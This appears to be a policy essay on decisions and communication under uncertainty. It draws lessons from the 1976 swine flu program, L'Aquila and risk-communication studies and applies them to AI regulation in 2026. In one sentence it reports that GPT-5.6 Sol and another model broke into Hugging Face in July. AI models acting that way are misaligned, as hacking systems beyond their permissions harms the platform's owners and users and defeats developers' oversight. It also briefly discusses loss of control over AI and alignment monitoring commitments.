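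Ford made more effort to find a dissenter than many leaders would have, but nobody had invited Russell Alexander, the adviser who had argued most for caution. Several of the scientists thought Ford had already decided, and one later regretted not having told him to wait until the threat was real. Some CDC staff who thought the program unwise told a CBS reporter instead. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that many of the program's supporters had other reasons for wanting it, such as showing the country what preventive medicine could do.

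### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Vaccinations began on October 1, and more than 40 million people had a shot within about ten weeks. In November, doctors began to report Guillain–Barré syndrome, an often paralyzing and sometimes fatal disorder, among people who had been vaccinated. Officials suspended the program on December 16. They later estimated that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times as likely, though the risk was only about one in 105,000. They put the risk of death at one in two million. For 40 million people, those rates mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives a similar figure, one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

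At the March 10 meeting, Alexander asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg draw on his question to advise any leader to ask the experts, before deciding, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. They also want officials to publish their assumptions. For example, the program's planners assumed that one dose per person would be enough, but trials showed that it wasn't enough for children.

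Alexander's question would have split Sencer's plan into two decisions. Manufacturers had to start production at once, because they grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and farmers would soon slaughter the roosters. But the government didn't have to decide in March whether to inject anyone. It could have stored the vaccine and begun mass vaccination after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

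Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travelers could spread the virus faster than that. Even the skeptics claimed only that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Stockpiling could therefore have led to many deaths if a severe pandemic had come. The case for it depended on how unlikely such a pandemic was, and the advisers had not disclosed their estimates of that probability.

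In February 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release some of the suspended vaccine, which also protected against another flu strain that was causing an outbreak in Florida. He added outsiders to the usual advisers, had them debate in public, and released the vaccine only for people at high risk. This worked well, though Califano faced a much smaller decision than Ford had.

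### The case for Ford's decision

Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination program, defended it 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little, and that if the virus had spread, the protection would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome. They also point out that in 1918 the widespread outbreaks came only in late summer, months after the first one, so a quiet spring in 1976 proved little.

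Rough numbers support them. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million people, the expected toll from the flu was 40,000 deaths at odds of one in 25, and 400 even at one in 2,500. Vaccinating 213 million people would have caused about 107 deaths from Guillain–Barré syndrome. A leader who had to choose between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing could reasonably have vaccinated, even while expecting no pandemic. Ford could also have stockpiled the vaccine, which makes the comparison much closer, but that was not among the four options in Sencer's memo.

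Sencer and Millar concede that launching the program as a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. They are less convincing when they write that the CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic and that one of Mathews's staff raised the comparison, because Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll among its facts.

### The White House and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, after export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that officials had found abilities in the model similar to those that prompted the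 restrictions on Anthropic.

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described the backlash. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, warned against abandoning a strategy of beating China through innovation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Mark Pincus supported clear regulation but complained of a "moving target". He has money at stake as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but his complaint is a good one. A company can't fix a model if it doesn't know which standard the model failed, and outsiders can't check whether officials treated rival companies equally.

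Approving customers one by one postponed the general release and moved the choice of early users from OpenAI to the government. The delay could reduce uncertainty only if someone used it to test the model. Vetting customers also did not address OpenAI's internal testing, so it could not have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol and another model from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

Voluntary federal review, in which officials test a model before its release, is better suited to reducing uncertainty because the testers don't work for the seller. The review is legally voluntary, but a request from a government that has just forced a rival's models offline is hard to refuse. Reviewers without legal powers also depend on what the company shows them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns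 its staff had raised months before the break-in. Like the doubters at the CDC, the people who saw the problem were far removed from anyone advising the president.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main argument against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

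The argument is partly right, because an American pause would not protect Americans from AI built in China. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI companies are reluctant to slow down alone for the same reason. Congress could remove that obstacle among American companies by requiring all of them to slow down, but it can't bind Chinese companies.

Critics reply that China's behavior isn't fixed. Nolan reports that some experts want an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with each side verifying the other's restraint. Verification would be difficult because inspectors can't easily tell from outside a data center what its computers are training, whereas they can count missiles. Still, "the Chinese won't pause" is a forecast of how another government would respond to an offer, so it needs evidence.

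The United States could also pause briefly without losing its lead if the lead is longer than the pause, but people disagree about how long the lead is. In June, Axios reported that two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, the United States had no lead to lose in that field, but holding back American models would also have protected fewer people.

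The weakest part of Bessent's argument is the claim that nothing else would matter. Losing control of a powerful AI system would matter whoever had built it. Suppose a delay raised the chance of China taking the lead by four percentage points and lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one. The delay would be worthwhile for anyone who considered the catastrophe more than four times as bad as China taking the lead. Bessent might reject those numbers, but without any numbers his argument would justify every risk. It also gives little reason to oppose audits and tests that companies can undergo while they keep working.

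### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside auditors, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

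On December 3, the White House published the accord's first five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. As of December 6, the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

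Audits can reduce uncertainty only once the auditors report. Until then, the accord mostly postpones the choice about binding rules, which Trump opposes. The five commitments also leave Alexander's question unanswered, because none of them specifies what an auditor would have to find before a company stopped a release or the government stepped in.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. The table shows where they differ.

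| Proposal | Main difference | What it would do about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan), revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Reduces it through evaluations, but postpones the choice of how safe is safe enough |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Shifts the final decision, and the blame for it, to officials |
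| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Reduces it through the evaluators, shifts the cost of accidents to developers, and could postpone stronger models |

Under the MONITOR Act, an official who approved a harmful model would probably face a congressional hearing, while one who delayed a useful model might never be criticized for it. The regulator would therefore tend to delay, though companies would lobby hard for approval. Liability avoids this problem because developers still make the decision and pay for mistakes, but it is weakest against disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer.

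The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Astra launched only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had helped make an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete. This pace of change is a reason to write laws that create a capable regulator and let it update the technical limits.

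### What company leaders want from the government

In their letter of July 28, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, the employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not yet for a slowdown. This request was similar to Alexander's stockpile. The tools would reduce uncertainty about whether a slowdown could work and postpone the choice of whether to have one. They would be most useful if governments also agreed on what would trigger a slowdown, because it is hard to decide during a race that a danger has become serious enough.

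Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The 90-day wait postpones a choice, and it reduces uncertainty only if outsiders can examine the model in the meantime. METR's review of Anthropic's August report on automated research took almost three months to appear, so 90 days is barely enough for work of that kind. The law would also need to specify which findings would extend the wait. Otherwise, a company could wait out the period and proceed.

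On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. This would shift the burden of proof to developers and postpone the most dangerous systems. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

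One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Engineers can make a model much better at hacking by training it on hacking tasks or giving it better tools, without making it any better at predicting text.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. This means an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Risk assessments and resident evaluators could have that effect, since a large company can afford them more easily. The 60-to-90-day wait fits the accusation less well, because it would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. It would give rivals time to catch up, unless the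 rules stopped them too.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than what their leaders write. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses tech companies of asking for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. It could answer Bores more convincingly by supporting one of those audit bills.

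## Telling the public what is not known

Whether a company or a government makes the final decision on a release, somebody has to explain it to people who can't inspect the model. If the speaker wrongly assures them that the model is safe, they may drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. Admitting doubt may frighten people or reduce their trust, and officials and executives often fear that more than giving false assurance. In experiments, though, trust usually falls only a little if the speaker is specific about how much doubt there is.

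### What a range costs

The most direct evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate and a vague warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

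| What people read | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague warning lowered trust in the number by a full point, while the small drop from adding a range could have been due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, they found that a range did lower trust, but by only 0.15 standard deviations for the number and 0.03 for the source. The vague warning lowered trust by 0.55 and 0.21. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on the unemployment rate. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure of 3.9% thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other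 readers did.

Two of the findings give less support to advocates of openness. People noticed that a figure came with a range but hardly reacted to the range's width, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether it was wide for that kind of figure. Admitting uncertainty also never increased trust, so these experiments don't support recommending candor as a way to build trust.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also tested forecasts, which are closer to what an AI company can offer. In Britain, 2,309 people read an estimate of average daily deaths for either the past week or the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. For both past and future deaths, the range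 didn't measurably reduce trust in the number or its source. A vague warning reduced trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations but left trust in its source unchanged.

Some researchers have found a larger loss of trust. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported that Americans trusted scientists less after seeing a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range rather than a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

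We have learned more about worry than about trust from experiments on AI risk. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI catastrophes, present-day harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and they still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. A warning can therefore alarm people, which is appropriate if the warning is true. But people might react differently to a warning from a company about to release a model than to a news headline.

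None of these studies reproduces an emergency. People answering a survey about unemployment have nothing to decide, and they read one message instead of many conflicting ones. The BBC readers also trusted the statisticians to begin with, at 5.3 out of 7, while about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who already distrust a company may see a range as a way of avoiding blame.

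### When a confident forecast fails

In the studies described so far, participants never learned whether the numbers were right. In 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested how people respond to forecast errors. Their participants played road managers who decided each night whether to treat the roads against ice. Those who received the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who received only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust when forecasts were wrong.

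Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark later studied how much credibility experts lose when an event they called unlikely happens. Experts lost the least when they had given the chance as a number, whether a single figure or a range. People can see from "20%" that the event should happen one time in five, which they can't see from "unlikely".

Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could increase support at first, but that a later reversal could shrink the gain or even reduce trust in science. The early gain makes reassurance tempting. If a company calls models safe when it is 95% sure they are harmless, it will look right 19 times out of 20. The executive who reassures the public benefits immediately and may have left before one of those models causes harm.

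### What "a fair chance" means

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had about a 65% chance in mind and was surprised that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

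"Serious possibility" is a verbal probability, a word or phrase used in place of a number. In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed giving such phrases fixed meanings, so that "probable", for example, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues objected that numbers would make a guess look like a measurement. The objection is fair when analysts give a single figure, but they can answer it by giving a range.

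A well-known failure to convey a probability in words came in early 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later said that his group had put the chance of success at about 30 percent. That April, about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

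The phrase was only partly to blame. The chiefs had reviewed a plan to land at a different site, and Kennedy later moved the landing and cut back the air strikes. He might also have accepted a 30% chance of success, but nobody gave him that figure to consider.

Publishing definitions of probability words helps less than one might expect. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, studied how people understood sentences from its reports. According to Mother Jones' *Study* (2014), he and his colleagues tested people at one university, then a representative sample of Americans, and then people in some two dozen countries. They repeatedly found that people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*,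 a manual from the European Food Safety Authority, summarizes the pattern as people underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones.

In the American study, people could click on a table of the panel's definitions but did so one time in eight, and only 27% of their interpretations matched the definitions. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised matches to 40%. Fordham University reported that in the international study, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

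In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with 924 people and eight sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how much each person's interpretation of a phrase overlapped with its official range. If "very unlikely" officially means 5–20% and a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers added in brackets. Definitions in a separate table or a pop-up helped much less.

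Experts have the same trouble with words from their own field. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecasters may use the word this way because even a 10% chance feels high when an avalanche could kill someone.

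The stakes probably affect how people read AI companies' risk ratings too. When Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", readers didn't learn how large the increase was. Someone thinking of ordinary business risks might take "low" to mean one in 20, while someone thinking of extinction might take it to mean one in a million.

### False reassurance at L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists considered unreliable. On March 31, Italy's civil protection agency held a meeting of experts in the city. Its deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the small quakes were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with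 a glass of wine.

That explanation was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as almost 3,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4, and a series of small quakes makes a large one *more* likely. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many residents had traditionally spent the night outside after a strong tremor. Some bereaved families testified that their relatives had stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them.

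In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecution had accused the seven of assessing the danger poorly and giving the public misleading information. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

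The officials could not reasonably have emptied the city, because a major earthquake was still improbable in any given week. They could still have told people that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that sleeping outside after a strong tremor was sensible for anyone in an old building. They seem to have worried about panic, though sociologists who study disasters have found that panic is much rarer than officials expect.

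An AI company's reassurance can also make people drop easy precautions. A customer who hears that an AI agent is safe may give it passwords or let it delete files without asking first. A company that thinks an accident is unlikely can still recommend limits on the agent's access.

### One number for doom

AI researchers and executives often express their fears as a single probability, popularly called "p(doom)", such as Irving's 50%. A number is clearer than a word like "likely" only if people know exactly what event it refers to.

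Suppose two researchers both put the risk from AI at 10%. The first means the total chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040. The second means the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence *if somebody builds one*, and thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone will by 2040. The second researcher therefore puts the overall chance of losing control by then at 3%, which includes some futures in which people survive. The two may also disagree about whether governments will intervene, which can matter more than any difference in their views of the technology.

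Waiting to see whether a one-time event happens can't show whether a 10% forecast of it was right, but people can check the forecaster's record on other questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This error is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of danger less, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right, because people can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about how dangerous it is.

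A single number mostly reflects how worried the speaker is. It is more useful if the speaker also states the event it refers to, the deadline, the assumptions behind it and what evidence would change it.

### Leaders who warn and keep building

During the alarm of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Thompson (2026) quotes the remark in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* and complains that people at AI companies issue such warnings and then go back to building stronger models, often describing their progress in a tone indistinguishable from bragging.

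A warning can be true even if the person giving it doesn't act on it, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. AI leaders can also keep building without contradicting themselves by relying on the usual argument against one company pausing alone. But an executive who only wanted to advertise a powerful product could say the same thing.

The public seems able to believe a danger is real while distrusting the people who warn about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, the share who distrusted AI leaders and the share concerned about human survival were large enough that at least 47% of respondents must have been in both groups. The poll can't show whether the leaders' warnings caused any of that concern.

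Actions, especially those that require a sacrifice, are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Umoh argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently. By that standard, OpenAI's two-week training pause was more informative than a speech, because OpenAI gave up time in a race. Amodei's September proposal for limits depended on coordination across the industry, so Anthropic would sacrifice little unless its rivals agreed. The proposal may be sincere, but listeners learn less about Amodei's beliefs from it than they would if Anthropic made a sacrifice alone.

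### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to describe a danger whose details might help attackers. The first public warning came from the government. On December 2, the NSA, which is responsible for protecting classified US networks, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

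In that separate notice, the NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. They are compatible, since a danger can be serious without being immediate or widespread, but officials did not explain this.

Other people filled the gap with guesses. Soghoian (2026) collected several in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, advised people to assume that the flaws affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds used on the web. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Schneier had heard from a reliable source that a widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but pointed out that cryptographers use this word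 differently from most people. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own statement, confirming that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had disclosed whether the discoveries merely weakened the mathematical assumptions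 behind the affected systems or broke them completely.

The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply that week, mostly before the companies' statement. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) covered the drop on December 3, the day after the government's warnings. Early on December 5, the price was below $41,000, about half its level on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The statement lifted the price by about 3% within minutes, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon.

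The warnings can't explain the whole decline either. Bitcoin had already fallen from roughly $82,000 in early November to $59,600 on December 1, and investors were also worried about rising interest rates. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay note in *The world is not ending* (2026) that rumors about AI and encryption had peaked the week before the government spoke. So the episode doesn't show how much alarm an admission of danger causes by itself.

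Withholding the details made sense because naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. But people who run computer systems need to know what to replace first. Soghoian warned that a rushed, poorly planned upgrade could take important systems down.

The companies could probably have said more without helping attackers. They could have explained whether "immediate" meant weeks or years, promised a date for the next update and named independent cryptographers who had checked the findings. The timing matters because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Medical records will still be sensitive in five years, though a stolen credit card number may be useless by then.

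The most informative part of the statement was Anthropic and OpenAI's commitment to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They had originally planned to take several years. Meeting the earlier deadline is expensive, and it gives other organizations a date to compare with their own plans.

### A release statement, vague and specific

The table illustrates two ways a company might announce a fictional model called Heron. Each column is a complete statement, read from top to bottom.

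| Question | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| What did we test? | "We have tested Heron extensively." | "Over six weeks, our staff and an outside laboratory made 3,000 attempts to get Heron to write a working cyberattack." |
| What did we find? | "It performed very well, and we are confident in its safety." | "Six attempts succeeded, or one in 500. We have blocked the method they used but have not repeated the full test." |
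| What don't we know? | "As with any new technology, some uncertainty remains." | "We don't know how Heron will behave with tools we haven't tested. We think there is about a one in 1,000 chance (range: one in 5,000 to one in 200) that it will contribute to an attack costing over $1 billion in its first year. This is a judgment, not a measurement." |
| What would make us stop? | "We will monitor the situation closely and act if necessary." | "We will switch off Heron within 24 hours if we confirm that it helped cause an attack costing over $10 million, or if outside testers get past our safeguards in more than one attempt in 100." |
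| Who can check? | "Safety is our highest priority." | "The laboratory has our full results and will publish its findings on May 1. We can't edit or block them." |

The specific version follows the advice drawn from the experiments by giving a best estimate with a range and defining the event. Budescu (2016) similarly advised the climate panel to let its authors add a narrower range beside a probability word when the data justified it, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

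It also exposes the company to more criticism. A journalist can put the one-in-200 figure in a headline, and a lawyer can quote it in court. Some readers will decide that the company shouldn't release Heron at all, which is a reasonable response. The experiments suggest that giving a range won't reduce trust in the company much, but their participants were reading about unemployment and COVID-19 deaths. People might react more strongly to reading about the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

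If something goes wrong, people can compare what happened with what the company said it knew, and check whether the company stopped when it had promised to. A vague statement gives them almost nothing to check. This protects the company that issued it, and may make that company look safer than a competitor that publishes numbers. A law requiring every developer to answer the same five questions would remove much of that advantage.
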